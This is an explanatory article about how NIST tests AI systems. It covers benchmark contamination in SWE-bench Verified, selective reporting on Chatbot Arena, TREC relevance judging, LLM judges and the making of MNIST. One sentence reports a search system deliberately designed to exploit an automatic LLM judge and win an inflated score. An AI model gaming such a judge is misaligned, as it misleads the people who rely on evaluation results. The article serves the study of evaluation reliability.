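# How NIST tests AI: benchmark requirements, test data and audits of submitted models

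## What NIST is and why it might test AI

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the national measurement laboratory of the United States. It is part of the Department of Commerce and has its main campuses in Gaithersburg, Maryland, and Boulder, Colorado. Congress founded it in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, and it took its present name in 1988. Much of its work has little to do with AI. NIST calibrates instruments, distributes official time, accredits testing laboratories and supplies reference materials, which are carefully measured samples that other laboratories use to check their equipment. It also tests software. According to *SI measurement and evaluation*, an overview on NIST's website, the agency's AI testing began in the late 1960s with automated fingerprint identification and has since grown to hundreds of evaluations covering thousands of systems.

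NIST describes itself as a "non-regulatory federal agency". It can publish a standard and explain why companies should follow it, but it cannot punish those that don't. IEEE's *NIST*, a profile from the engineers' professional association, also notes that the agency does not enforce standards as mandatory. A 1995 law made NIST the coordinator of federal agencies' work on technical standards but gave it no control over those agencies, as the online guide *U.S. Standards System* points out. A NIST document becomes binding only when someone else adopts it, such as a purchaser who writes it into a contract.

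### The mandate for AI

NIST's instructions on AI come mostly from the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The relevant section, now 15 U.S.C. § 278h-1, separates what NIST "shall" do from what its director "may" do. NIST must advance standards and guidelines for AI, support guidelines for detecting bias in training data and applications, help write technical standards, and develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. The director may support work on benchmarks and "auditing mechanisms" and may produce datasets for AI research. A 2022 amendment also allows the director to set up testbeds, which are controlled environments where engineers look for conditions that make a system fail or leave it open to attack. Nearly all the testing is therefore optional, and a director who stopped it would probably not violate the section.

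The section also does not require companies to submit models, disclose training data, use NIST benchmarks or withdraw systems that test badly, and it sets no penalties. Supporting research into auditing mechanisms falls short of auditing a particular company's model. Congress authorized $64 million for the work in fiscal 2021, rising to $93.7 million in 2025, and listed no sum for later years. An authorization only permits spending, and a separate appropriation has to supply the money. Another provision, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *42 U.S.C. § 18937*, directs NIST to continue its AI work and expand its scientific staff and research infrastructure.

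The part of NIST that tests the most advanced models has had three names. It began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* described as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". Describing its job at an awards ceremony a few days earlier, Lutnick said that people want somewhere to ask whether anyone has checked a model, but "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. By October 2026 the unit had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though its news items still call it CAISI.

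The term "super intelligence" comes from an executive order of 29 September 2026, The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI", except in statutory documents. According to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), the order defines the new term by pointing to the existing legal definition of AI, so only the label has changed. In the technology industry the term usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond any human's, but on NIST's website it now also covers the fingerprint matchers of the 1960s.

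### What a benchmark is

*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark as one or more datasets paired with a metric, which researchers adopt as a common way of comparing methods. The test set is the part of the data used to score models, and the ground truth is the set of answers their output is scored against. A person or a procedure had to settle each answer, so the answers are not always as certain as the term "ground truth" suggests.

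SWE-bench Verified, for some time the standard test of programming ability, is one example. It consists of 500 real bugs from open-source software projects. A model receives the bug report and the code as it was at the time, and must write a fix. Automatic tests, which the model does not see, check whether the fix works. The reference answer, known as the gold patch, is the fix that a human programmer actually made.

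One of the 500 faults concerns Django, a toolkit for building websites. Its login function queried the database even when nobody had supplied a username, and the human repair made the function stop at once if either the username or the password was missing. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how researchers gave the company's model GPT-5.2 the task's identification number and a fragment of the fault report, and asked it to recall the repair. It produced the right one, including the password check, which the fragment had not mentioned. This is called contamination, which means that test items, or close copies of them, were in the training data. A pass on this item therefore doesn't show whether a model is good at repairing software or remembers the answer.

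One defence is sequestered data, test data that developers never see. The organizer keeps the data and runs the model on it. NIST's AITE program offers such a "sequestered testbed environment". A challenge dataset is test data, public or sequestered, that an organizer uses to set many developers the same task. In an audit, an outside body either measures a model or checks a result the developer has reported.

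### Why developers' own scores meet distrust

The Django case was not the only one. OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns on each SWE-bench Verified problem. All three could reproduce gold patches or the exact wording of problem statements for at least some tasks. Because the questioning model had the answers and could have leaked them, OpenAI used another model to check for leaks and then reviewed the strongest cases by hand. The results show that contamination happened, but not how many points of any score came from memory.

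Another way to check whether a model has trained on test questions is to give it problems published after its training data ends. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, reports that DeepSeek models and GPT-4o did sharply worse on such programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. It adds that these later subsets can be noisy, and that filters which search training data for matching text miss paraphrased questions. Wohnig and colleagues cite an experiment with MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models, in which GPT-4 correctly guessed a hidden answer option 57% of the time.

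The ground truth can also be flawed. OpenAI had engineers re-examine 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that one of its models could not solve consistently, and they found serious defects in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. That is about one in six of the whole set. In one problem, the tests required a function with a particular name that the description never mentioned, so correct repairs failed. OpenAI had built this version of the benchmark, with three experts reviewing each candidate problem.

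Selective reporting does its damage even where every question is sound and fresh. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. The votes feed a rating for each model. The site let some developers test many versions privately and publish only the best, and Meta had 27 private versions there shortly before it released Llama 4. The trouble is statistical. Suppose a developer enters N versions of equal underlying skill, and version k receives an estimated rating b_k, which is its true skill plus some luck in the voting. Then

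E[max(b_1, …, b_N)] > E[b_k] for any N of 2 or more,

so the best of several ratings is on average higher than an honest single rating, although no version is better than the others. In the researchers' simulation, choosing the best of 20 versions added about 50 points. They also tried it for real, by entering two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. That gap lies well within the margin of error, which was roughly 20 points either way for each copy, but a developer who may publish just the higher figure turns luck into rank. Eight of the thirteen authors worked at Cohere or its research arm, and Cohere had models of its own on the leaderboard. The result with the identical copies does not depend on their motives.

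Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said that Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit" and that different models were used for different benchmarks. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes the remark in a discussion of benchmark gaming.

Tuning to the test is harder to police because it can happen without any leaked questions. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on a fixed budget, changing only the share of training examples that came from Chatbot Arena. Raising that share from 0% to 70% lifted the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made of similar questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The gain on other tasks was small, so the higher ArenaHard score reflected skill at that sort of question rather than general ability. Keeping the questions secret would not have helped much, since the developer already knew what they would be like.

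Scores from different developers can also be hard to compare. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. In 22 reports, developers copied some or all of their rivals' scores from other documents, where the test conditions may have differed. They reran the rival models under the same set-up as their own in only eight reports, and only eight included a third-party evaluation.

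### The case for an outside examiner

Each of these practices benefits the developers who use it and makes those who abstain look worse on the leaderboard. That is the main argument for leaving the testing to someone with no model to sell. Wohnig and colleagues compare the situation with university entrance and bar examinations, where candidates do not mark their own papers. They want the questions kept secret and steadily replaced, every model tested in the same sealed environment, and retired questions published so that outsiders can check them.

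Being a third party is not enough, though. Chatbot Arena was a third party, but its rules favoured a few large companies. Epoch AI, the research group that built the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, was also a third party. According to *The Benchmark Trap*, OpenAI paid for that benchmark, the two kept the arrangement quiet until OpenAI announced its o3 model, and OpenAI promised only verbally not to train on the questions. Wohnig and colleagues concede that a private benchmark gives its curator sole control over access, updates and scoring, and that outsiders may have no way to check the curator.

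NIST has some obvious advantages as a tester of AI. It sells no models, it has decades of experience running tests, and Congress funds it. But *Envisioning a Thriving Ecosystem for Testing & Evaluating Advanced AI*, a comment that Gruetzemacher, Kilian and colleagues sent to NIST in 2024, identifies two important weaknesses. The first is that a presidential administration could steer the agencies that do the testing. The second concerns expertise. NIST belongs to an engineering tradition that certifies systems by careful measurement, while the newer search for dangerous abilities in advanced models grew up close to the AI developers and far from that tradition. A fingerprint match is either right or wrong, but much of what a chatbot writes can't be judged that way. Gruetzemacher, Kilian and colleagues also proposed a national testing center that could charge developers fees, which would help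 with funding but make the center somewhat dependent on them.

CAISI's official tasks include acting as industry's main point of contact in government, representing American interests abroad and helping to secure American "dominance" of international standards. Despite these duties, it may still measure models accurately, but its neutrality is easier to trust when it compares two American models than when it compares an American model with a foreign one.

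### Three jobs and four questions

"Testing AI" covers three different jobs, and NIST could be good at one and poor at another.

Setting requirements means writing down the conditions that a benchmark or a reported score must meet before it supports a claim. For example, a rule that every submitted score stays public would deal with the private model versions on Chatbot Arena. Setting requirements takes expertise and agreement but little computing, though voluntary requirements may change little.

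Supplying data means producing test questions and trustworthy answers, and either releasing them or keeping them private. This is the direct remedy for contamination, but it is expensive, as the defects in SWE-bench Verified suggest, and the questions lose their value once they become public.

Running submissions means testing other people's models under the same conditions and reporting the results. This prevents a developer from swapping models between tests or citing a rival's score from an old report. It also requires computing power and access to the models. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but NIST needs the developer's consent to test an unreleased one.

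To judge a test, it helps to ask who decided what counted as correct, who held the data, who ran the test, and what followed from the result. For SWE-bench Verified, the programmers who wrote the original repairs and tests decided what was correct, with some screening by engineers working with OpenAI. Nobody held the data back, since the problems and their solutions were on the public internet. Developers ran the test on their own models and mostly used the scores in announcements of new models. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting its scores and made a non-binding recommendation that other developers do the same.

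## Expert judges in the TREC text-search evaluations

The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) is a yearly evaluation of search systems that NIST has run since 1992, with the Department of Defense as co-sponsor. Developers run their systems on a shared collection of documents, and NIST hires people to read the results and decide which documents meet the request. Unlike the answers in SWE-bench Verified, those in TREC don't exist until the submissions have come in, so nobody can have trained on them. However, the ground truth is a matter of opinion, because search has no equivalent of the automatic tests that a software repair passes or fails.

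TREC began because researchers had too little data. According to *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010), the largest collection in common use before TREC held about 12,000 documents, and commercial search companies doubted that methods proven at that scale would work on their own databases. Donna Harman, a NIST researcher, had assembled about 750,000 documents for a Defense Department program and persuaded its managers to release them and pay for an open competition. About 25 organizations entered the first competition.

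### A year of TREC

Each December a program committee from government, industry and academia chooses the coming year's tracks, mostly from proposals by outside groups. A track is a separate task with its own documents, questions and scoring. Past tracks have covered spam, genomics, legal records and video. NIST later sought input from a much larger group when it asked the public to comment on its draft guidance for language-model benchmarks.

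Participants receive the documents around March and the topics in late spring. A topic describes what a searcher wants. Its classic form has a short title, a one- or two-sentence description, and a narrative that explains what would count as relevant. Participants turn the topics into queries, run them on their own machines and send NIST a ranked list of documents for each topic. They have six to eight weeks, too little time to change their systems much. The original "ad hoc" task had 50 new topics a year, and participants submitted their top 1,000 documents for each, according to the UMBC lecture *Test Collections*. Scores come out in early autumn, and in November everyone meets to discuss them, including what went wrong. Rowe and colleagues found that such openness about failure was rare even among academics.

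Many tracks use former intelligence analysts as assessors. Ian Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, describes a typical team as six contractors who work for two to four weeks and whom NIST has to train and monitor. The person who wrote a topic also judges the documents for it, so the judge knows what the request meant. When a track needs specialists, someone has to find and pay them. The organizer of the genomics track, for example, won a National Science Foundation grant to hire its assessors.

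### Pooling and average precision

Judging 750,000 documents for each of 50 topics would take 37.5 million judgments, too many for six assessors. TREC therefore uses pooling, a method that Karen Spärck Jones and Keith van Rijsbergen proposed in 1975. NIST takes the top 100 or so documents from each submission, removes the duplicates and gives the remaining pool to the assessors. Nobody reads the documents outside the pool, and they all count as irrelevant.

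How much this matters depends on the scoring. Suppose a topic has three relevant documents, and a system places them at ranks 1, 3 and 6. Precision is the share of the documents so far that are relevant. It is 1/1 at the first relevant document, 2/3 at the second and 3/6 at the third. Average precision is the mean of these values:

(1/1 + 2/3 + 3/6) / 3 ≈ 0.72.

The divisor is the number of known relevant documents for the topic, so a relevant document that the system never retrieves contributes zero. The system's overall score, mean average precision, is the mean of its scores across all topics.

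Suppose this is a new system whose results never went into the pool, and that the document it ranked second was also relevant, but no assessor saw it. With four relevant documents at ranks 1, 2, 3 and 6, the score should be (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/3 + 4/6) / 4, or about 0.92. The system loses about a fifth of that score because it found a relevant document that the older systems missed.

In practice, the damage to the early collections was small. In her NIST slides *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, Ellen Voorhees cites a 1998 study by Justin Zobel, who found that TREC's pools missed relevant documents. The missing documents were concentrated in certain topics but spread fairly evenly across systems, and the collections showed no bias against systems that had not contributed to the pool. Organizers can check for such bias with the "leave out uniques" test, described in slides from CLEF, a European evaluation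 series. They delete the relevant documents that only one team found, rescore everyone and see how far that team falls.

Pooling works less well as collections grow. The pool cannot grow in proportion because assessors cost money. In a huge collection, documents that repeat the words of the topic fill the top 100 places, so assessors never see relevant documents that use different words. NIST now discourages use of its 2021 Deep Learning track collection because a large increase in the collection's size had biased the pool.

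### How far the assessors disagree

An obvious objection to TREC is that another assessor might have judged different documents relevant. Voorhees tested this in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, using topics from the 1995 conference. Two assessors besides the original one judged each topic, and 14 people took part in all. They judged samples of up to 200 documents that the original assessor had called relevant and 200 that the original assessor had rejected. Voorhees dropped one topic because an assessor found nothing relevant for it, which left 48.

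The usual measure of agreement between assessors is overlap, the number of documents that both call relevant divided by the number that at least one does. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth*, a 2012 reanalysis, gives Voorhees's figures as 0.421 and 0.494 for the two new assessors against the original one. These figures overstate agreement, because the sample contained most of the documents first judged relevant and only a small share of the rest. For the whole pool, the reanalysis puts the overlap at about 0.30 and 0.35.

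Voorhees then ranked the competing systems again and again, using a different mixture of the three assessors' judgments each time, and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, and the mean was 0.938. The main task had 33 systems, or 528 pairs, so about 16 pairs changed order. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, quote lower figures for Voorhees's work, an overlap of 0.36 and a tau of 0.890. That tau would still leave all but about 29 pairs in the same order.

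Experts can therefore disagree about most of the items and still agree about which system is better. A strict assessor lowers every system's score. An assessor's more unusual judgments help different systems on different topics, so their effects mostly cancel out over 48 topics. Voorhees reports similar results with other topics, measures and groups of assessors.

The scores themselves do change with the assessor, however, and Voorhees calls it invalid to compare scores from two different TREC collections. To measure progress, researchers had to run successive versions of a system on the same documents. Chris Buckley and two colleagues did this with a system called SMART on the 1992 collection and found gains of 20% to 25% a year. Search effectiveness roughly doubled in TREC's first six years, according to TREC. But a test that only compares products is little help to a buyer who wants a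 guarantee that a product finds 80% of the relevant documents. Voorhees put the practical ceiling at 65% precision with 65% recall, according to another set of NIST slides, *What is going on here?*. Recall is the share of all relevant documents that a system finds. A system that scored above that level would probably agree with one assessor more closely than a second human expert could. The same limit applies to scoring chatbots on annotators' opinions, as NIST later did in its ARIA pilot.

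The rankings are not always stable either. In simulations cited in the 2012 reanalysis, liberal assessors, who readily accept documents as relevant, disrupted the order of systems, while conservative assessors left it intact. Correcting assessors' errors also changed the relative scores a great deal in TREC's Legal track, where people played a large part in producing the results. When a person guides a search, the results reflect that person's idea of relevance, and the score depends on whether the assessor shares it.

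Parry and colleagues repeated Voorhees's experiment on the 2019 Deep Learning track, where topics are bare queries without a description or narrative and assessors grade short passages on a four-point scale. Eight academics in the field supplied new judgments, two for each topic. Overlap fell to 0.15, but tau was 0.897, so Voorhees's main result held. But they also found a newer problem, which was that some systems dropped sharply, especially proprietary language models and systems trained on their output.

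Parry and colleagues also scored the human judges as if they were search systems. They used nDCG@10, which gives more credit for ranking better documents higher in the first ten results. The judges scored about 0.81, and the leading systems scored 0.78 to 0.80. The researchers suspect that any higher score would show that a system had been fitted to the preferences of the 2019 assessors. This could happen without cheating, because developers choose which models to build on by their results on the collection, which 32 papers cited at just two conferences in 2024. TREC's answers are secret only until NIST publishes them, and a popular collection becomes less useful for testing systems over time.

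### What TREC cost and what it was worth

In 2008 NIST hired the research institute RTI International to estimate the economic value of TREC. In the resulting report, Rowe and colleagues put the program's cost from 1991 to 2009 at $29.0 million in 2009 dollars. NIST paid $11.2 million, the Defense Department's research agency DARPA paid $5.9 million, and other government bodies, including the National Security Agency and the CIA, paid $10.1 million. Universities and other outside organizations covered the rest. One passage of the report gives the total as $41.7 million, but the itemized costs add up to $29 million, and Link, Rowe and Wood (2011) later gave the same figure for public support. The whole program cost $1.7 million in 2009, and Congress authorized nearly 40 times that amount for NIST's AI work in fiscal 2021.

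The benefits were much harder to estimate. TREC's collections have no market price, and researchers struggled to say what they would have done without them. The survey therefore used a bidding game. It asked each respondent whether TREC had been worth at least a certain sum of money to their organization, then repeated the question with a higher sum if they said yes or a lower one if they said no.

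A formula set the first sum by adding a data-subscription fee ($200,000 for companies, $20,000 for universities) to half the yearly cost of the organization's search researchers, then multiplying the result by the number of years the organization had used TREC. A company with ten such researchers and five years of use would first have been asked about roughly $4.7 million.

Organizations in the survey reported benefits of $105 million, which Rowe and colleagues scaled up to $153 million to include those that had not answered. After discounting at 7% a year, the benefits were 3.35 times the costs using the reported figure and 5.07 times using the scaled one.

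These ratios are less exact than they look. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that people in bidding games tend to stay near the first number they hear. In this survey, that number was often in the millions. They also concede that people who had benefited from TREC were more likely to answer. They could use only 93 of the 404 responses, those from people who named an American employer, and 28 of those 93 people worked for private companies. About $90 million of the $105 million came from the private sector, so most of the estimate depends on the answers of a couple of dozen people. The costs leave out the time that participants spent on TREC.

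Other errors make the total too low, because it excludes foreign researchers and people who only use search engines. Respondents thought that web searches took far less time in 2009 than in 1999 and credited TREC with 32% of the improvement, but Rowe and colleagues judged those answers too subjective to convert into a dollar value. TREC would have lost money only if the reported benefits were overstated more than threefold. A survey like this could be that far off, but TREC cost so little that a few commercial successes could have paid for it. One such success may be Inktomi, a search engine that Eric Brewer of Berkeley built around a formula from a TREC paper.

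Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, told the researchers that TREC's influence on web search had declined from the early 2000s because its collections had not kept pace with those of the search companies.

### Language models as judges

Assessors are slow and expensive, and a language model can imitate their work if it is given a topic and a document and asked whether the document is relevant. Paul Thomas and colleagues tried this for a major commercial search engine and found the model's labels "more accurate than any third-party labeler, including staff", as well as faster and many times cheaper. Soboroff, who quotes them, says their evidence shows that the model matched crowd workers but did not beat a trained team.

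TREC ran its own trial in 2024, at its 33rd conference, in a track for systems that retrieve documents and then write an answer from them. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024), which Soboroff co-wrote, compares the judgments of NIST's assessors with those of an automatic tool, UMBRELA, and with mixtures of the two. UMBRELA's judgments ranked the systems in much the same order as the assessors' did, which was a good result by Voorhees's standard, under which only the ranking matters. The assessors were stricter than UMBRELA, and the mixtures brought no obvious benefit for their extra cost.

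Soboroff nevertheless opposes the practice. He argues that judging relevance and searching are the same task, because both mean predicting which documents a person would want. If the model were the best available judge, developers would use it as the search engine. The answer key also limits what an evaluation can measure. A ranking that puts every document in the key ahead of all others gets the maximum score, and if a better system finds a relevant document that the key omits, its score goes down. A key written by a language model therefore cannot show that a system is better than that model, and next year's model will look worse than this year's because its judgments differ.

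Soboroff and two colleagues published an experiment in 2001 that shows an extreme form of the effect. They randomly labelled documents from the pool as relevant and scored the systems against those labels. The best systems looked like the worst, because random labels favour documents that many systems retrieve, and the best systems are good partly because they find documents that the others miss.

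The ceiling applies to human keys as well, as Soboroff admits, and the scores that Parry and colleagues measured are already close to it, so the ceiling alone is no reason to prefer people. The stronger reason is that a model's mistakes may not cancel out. Voorhees's rankings stayed stable because the assessors' quirks were unrelated to how any system worked. When the judge and the search system contain the same language model, they are likely to make the same mistakes, and those mistakes then count as correct answers. Marwah Alaofi and colleagues, for example, found that the passages that models wrongly accepted often contained words from the query. Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz entered a system in the 2024 track that they had designed to exploit an automatic judge, and reported in 2025 that it earned an artificially high score.

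All these experiments used models at least two years old, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes of the kind Alaofi found. The difficulty would remain, because developers would also use the newer models in their search systems. The two roles are already merging. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) is about using re-rankers, which sort a search system's first results into a better order, to write the answer key.

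Soboroff does see some uses for models. A model trained on the assessors' own judgments on a topic has information that the systems under test lack, and it can extend those judgments to documents that nobody has read. A model might also help catch assessors' mistakes, but Soboroff warns that it should not simply display "Did you mean 'relevant' instead?" because people tend to trust the computer more than they should.

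## Handwriting test data and the making of MNIST

Most people read most handwritten digits the same way, so digits cause little of the disagreement that Voorhees found among TREC's assessors. NIST's difficulty with digits came from its choice of writers. In the late 1980s the Census Bureau, which had heard for almost three decades that machines would soon read handwriting, asked NIST to help check the claim. NIST collected handwriting, published it as a series of "special databases", and ran a contest in 1992. Other researchers later rearranged the data into MNIST, a set of digits that became one of the most heavily used benchmarks in machine learning.

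### The 1992 conference

NIST collected the characters on a one-page form that asked people to print digits, letters and the preamble to the Constitution in boxes. Forms came back from 2,100 of 3,400 permanent Census field workers. A program called a segmenter cut the scanned pages into single characters, and NIST issued more than 300,000 of them as Special Database 3 early in 1992. Contestants could train their systems on this database or on their own data. In April they received a disk of about 85,000 new characters written by high-school students, without the answers. They had two weeks to return their systems' readings.

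*The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference* (Wilkinson, Geist and colleagues, 1992) reports on the contest. Twenty-nine groups from North America and Europe agreed to take part, and 26 submitted results from more than 45 systems. Participants included AT&T, IBM, Kodak and NIST. The task covered only isolated characters, so a good score did not show that a system could read a whole form.

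Contestants ran the test on their own machines without supervision, so a person could have read the characters and corrected the machine's answers. NIST and the Census Bureau therefore warned buyers not to choose a product based on these results. Several contestants wanted NIST to run or supervise the next test, since companies would use the scores in marketing anyway. One proposal was for contestants to send their programs to a central location, which is roughly what NIST later did for face recognition.

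About half of the systems misread fewer than 5% of the digits, 10% of the capitals and 20% of the lower-case letters. On digits, error rates ranged from 1.56%, for a system from the company OCR Systems, to 20.72%. AT&T came second with 3.16%. A person who read the first 10,000 digits at about two a second misread 1.57% of them.

The leading system, entered by OCR Systems, did much less well on another measure, which was how effectively it reduced errors by rejecting characters. A system can reject characters that it reads with low confidence and leave them for a clerk. With perfect rejection, it would reject only characters it would have misread, so a system with a 5% error rate could reach zero by rejecting 5% of the characters. Errors on digits initially fell at about 4% of this ideal rate for the OCR Systems entry, compared with between 24% and 72% for the other systems that Wilkinson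 and colleagues analysed. A census office that planned to have clerks check the doubtful characters might have done better with a lower-ranked system.

### Two groups of writers

Most contestants thought that the test characters looked different from the training characters and were harder to read. At one contestant's suggestion, Patrick Grother of NIST checked this with a simple classifier that compares each new image with labelled examples. He trained it on digits from 450 writers in one group and then tested it on digits from each group, always using different writers for training and testing. It made these errors:

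| Training digits | Tested on Census workers' digits | Tested on students' digits |
|---|---|---|
| Census workers | 1.7% | 6.8% |
| Students | 3.5% | 3.8% |

A classifier trained on the Census workers' digits made four times as many errors on the students' digits. One trained on the students' digits did about equally well on both, which suggests that the students wrote in a wider range of styles. For example, they crossed their sevens far more often. Kodak entered one system twice, and adding crossed sevens to the training data cut its error rate from 4.7% to 4.1%. A contest score therefore reflected both the quality of the recognition method and how well the developer's training data matched the students' writing.

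NIST's design is defensible because the Census Bureau needed machines that could read the writing of millions of people who had supplied no training data, and a test on unfamiliar writers checks for that ability. Wilkinson and colleagues also thought that students who had to fill out a form in class were probably closer in attitude to the general public than field workers who had chosen to return one to their employer.

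But the 500 students did not represent the public well, because all of them were in mathematics and science classes at a high school. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, a test score supports a claim about new cases when the test items are independent samples from the population in question. By that standard, the 1992 scores are evidence of how well the systems read the writing of similar students, but not of how well they would read the nation's census forms. To test generalization in the way the defence suggests, NIST would have needed a sample of ordinary households.

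The writers may not have caused the whole gap. NIST had separated the characters on the Census workers' forms with an older program, which often failed when characters touched or overlapped. From 500 forms with about 65,000 possible digits, it recovered 53,449, while the newer program recovered 58,646 from the students' forms. If the older program mostly lost the messy digits, the Census workers' writing would look neater than it was. For letters, both capital and lower-case, each group's writing was easiest for the classifier trained on that group, so the students' letters were different but not clearly harder. Grother concluded that the explanation based on the writers "has not been proven".

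One contestant proposed a good remedy: two tests, one on data like the training data and one on data from elsewhere. The first score would measure how well a method learns, and the drop on the second test would measure how well it copes with unfamiliar writing. NIST could have done this in 1992 by holding back some of the Census workers' forms and cutting up both sets with the same program.

### The remix

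Yann LeCun, Corinna Cortes and Christopher Burges, who had sat on the committee that organized the conference, chose to mix the two groups instead. They argued that the result of a learning experiment should not depend on which part of the data is used for training and which for testing. *The MNIST Database* describes how they divided the 500 students into two halves. The digits of 250 students, nearly 30,000 in all, went into a new training set, and those of the other 250 went into a new test set. They then added Census workers' digits until each set held 60,000, and made sure that no writer appeared in both. They also shrank each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels and centred it in an image of 28 by 28. The public version of MNIST, whose "M" stands for "modified", contains all 60,000 training images but only 10,000 test images, half from students and half from Census workers.

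Mixing the groups made MNIST better for comparing learning methods, because developers no longer gained an advantage from having their own examples of crossed sevens. MNIST also saved researchers the work of preparing images. The simplest method that LeCun and colleagues list got 12% of the test digits wrong, and LeNet-5, an early neural network for images, got 0.95% wrong. LeNet-5's error rate is not comparable with that of AT&T's best entry in 1992, which was more than three times as high, because half of the MNIST test consists of the neater Census digits and the training data now matches the test data.

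After the remix, the test also could no longer show how well a system would read handwriting from a group it was not trained on, which was what the Census Bureau most needed to know. An MNIST score measures performance on new writers from the same two groups that supplied the training data.

### What decades of reuse did to the scores

The other 50,000 test digits were never distributed, possibly because computers of the time handled large files slowly, and they were eventually lost. Meanwhile, hundreds of papers reported results on the same 10,000 digits. Researchers who keep the methods that score best on one test set may end up with methods that suit those particular images. The lost digits offered a way to measure this effect, because nobody could have tuned a method to them.

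Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, rebuilt the missing set from NIST's original images. The published description of how the MNIST images were made left out many details, so they guessed at the procedure, compared the results with the real MNIST training images, and adjusted the procedure until they could match each image to its source. They then applied it to the missing test digits. As a check, they rebuilt the 10,000 public test digits as well, and the error rates of their models on these differed from those on the official images by no more than about 0.01 percentage points. Their models had the following error rates on the official digits and on the 50,000 fresh ones:

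| Model | Official 10,000 digits | Fresh 50,000 digits |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 1.61% | 2.02% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| LeNet-5 variant | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% |
| Best model from a public MNIST challenge | 0.24% | 0.32% |

Three other models from the same challenge did 0.10 or 0.11 points worse. All ten models did worse on the fresh digits, by 0.08 to 0.41 points. The LeNet-5 variant's error rate rose by about a third.

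Reuse may not explain all of the increase. For nine of the ten models, the margins of error on the two scores overlap. All the models were also scored on the same 10,000 official test digits, so if those digits happened to be slightly easy, every model's official score would be slightly too good. Nearest neighbours has very little to tune, yet it still did 0.24 points worse, which suggests that chance explains some of the increase.

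The rankings hardly changed between the official digits and the fresh ones. The same model was best on both, and only two of the 45 pairs among the ten models swapped places. ResNet-18 overtook VGG-11, and one of the challenge models overtook the LeNet-5 variant. Kendall's tau, the measure Voorhees used for TREC, is about 0.91.

Yadav and Bottou explain this stability by the fact that all the models face the same digits. Suppose one classifier misreads 200 of 10,000 digits and another misreads 170. Each count has a margin of error of nearly 30, so the two ranges overlap, and the scores alone do not settle which classifier is better. But suppose also that both fail on the same 160 digits, so that the first fails alone on 40 and the second fails alone on 10. Only those 50 digits distinguish them. Writing n₁₂ for the digits that only the first misreads and n₂₁ for those that only the second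 misreads, the first is worse, with 95% confidence, if

n₁₂ − n₂₁ ≥ 1.7 × √(n₁₂ + n₂₁).

Here the difference is 30 and the threshold is about 12. The conclusion would still hold if this comparison were one of 4,545 on the same test set. An error rate taken by itself becomes unreliable after far fewer experiments. After 50, the margin around the first classifier's 2% error rate grows to half a point in each direction, which is too wide to distinguish it from the second classifier's 1.7%.

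Changing the writers quadrupled the error rate in Grother's experiment, while two decades of test set reuse raised the LeNet-5 variant's error rate by at most a third. Yadav and Bottou conclude that a change in the kind of data is far more dangerous than overuse of a suitable test set. However, their result concerns researchers who trained on the training set and used the test set only to choose between methods. It does not show that contamination is harmless when models have seen the answers during training, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. A model that had memorized the 10,000 official digits could top the MNIST ranking and still fail on new ones.

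### Keeping records and retiring the test

The reconstruction also revealed errors in MNIST's documentation. The published description gives the number of digits in NIST's test set as 58,527, but there are 58,646. It also uses the name of a different NIST database for that set. According to the MNIST website, the neater Census digits come first in the test file, but Yadav and Bottou found that the students' digits do.

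A rounding error that is now part of the benchmark left the average MNIST digit half a pixel off centre, and models trained on correctly centred digits do substantially worse on the official test. Correcting the test images under the old name would make new scores incomparable with old ones, so a corrected set needs its own name. Yadav and Bottou called their reconstruction QMNIST. In 1995 NIST gathered its handwriting collection, with forms from 3,600 writers and more than 800,000 character images, into Special Database 19. When it issued a second edition in a modern image format in 2016, it likewise kept the first available. NIST also points users to EMNIST, a later dataset that puts characters from this collection into MNIST's format. Because NIST had kept the original images and a record of who wrote each one, researchers could trace the MNIST digits to their writers 25 years later.

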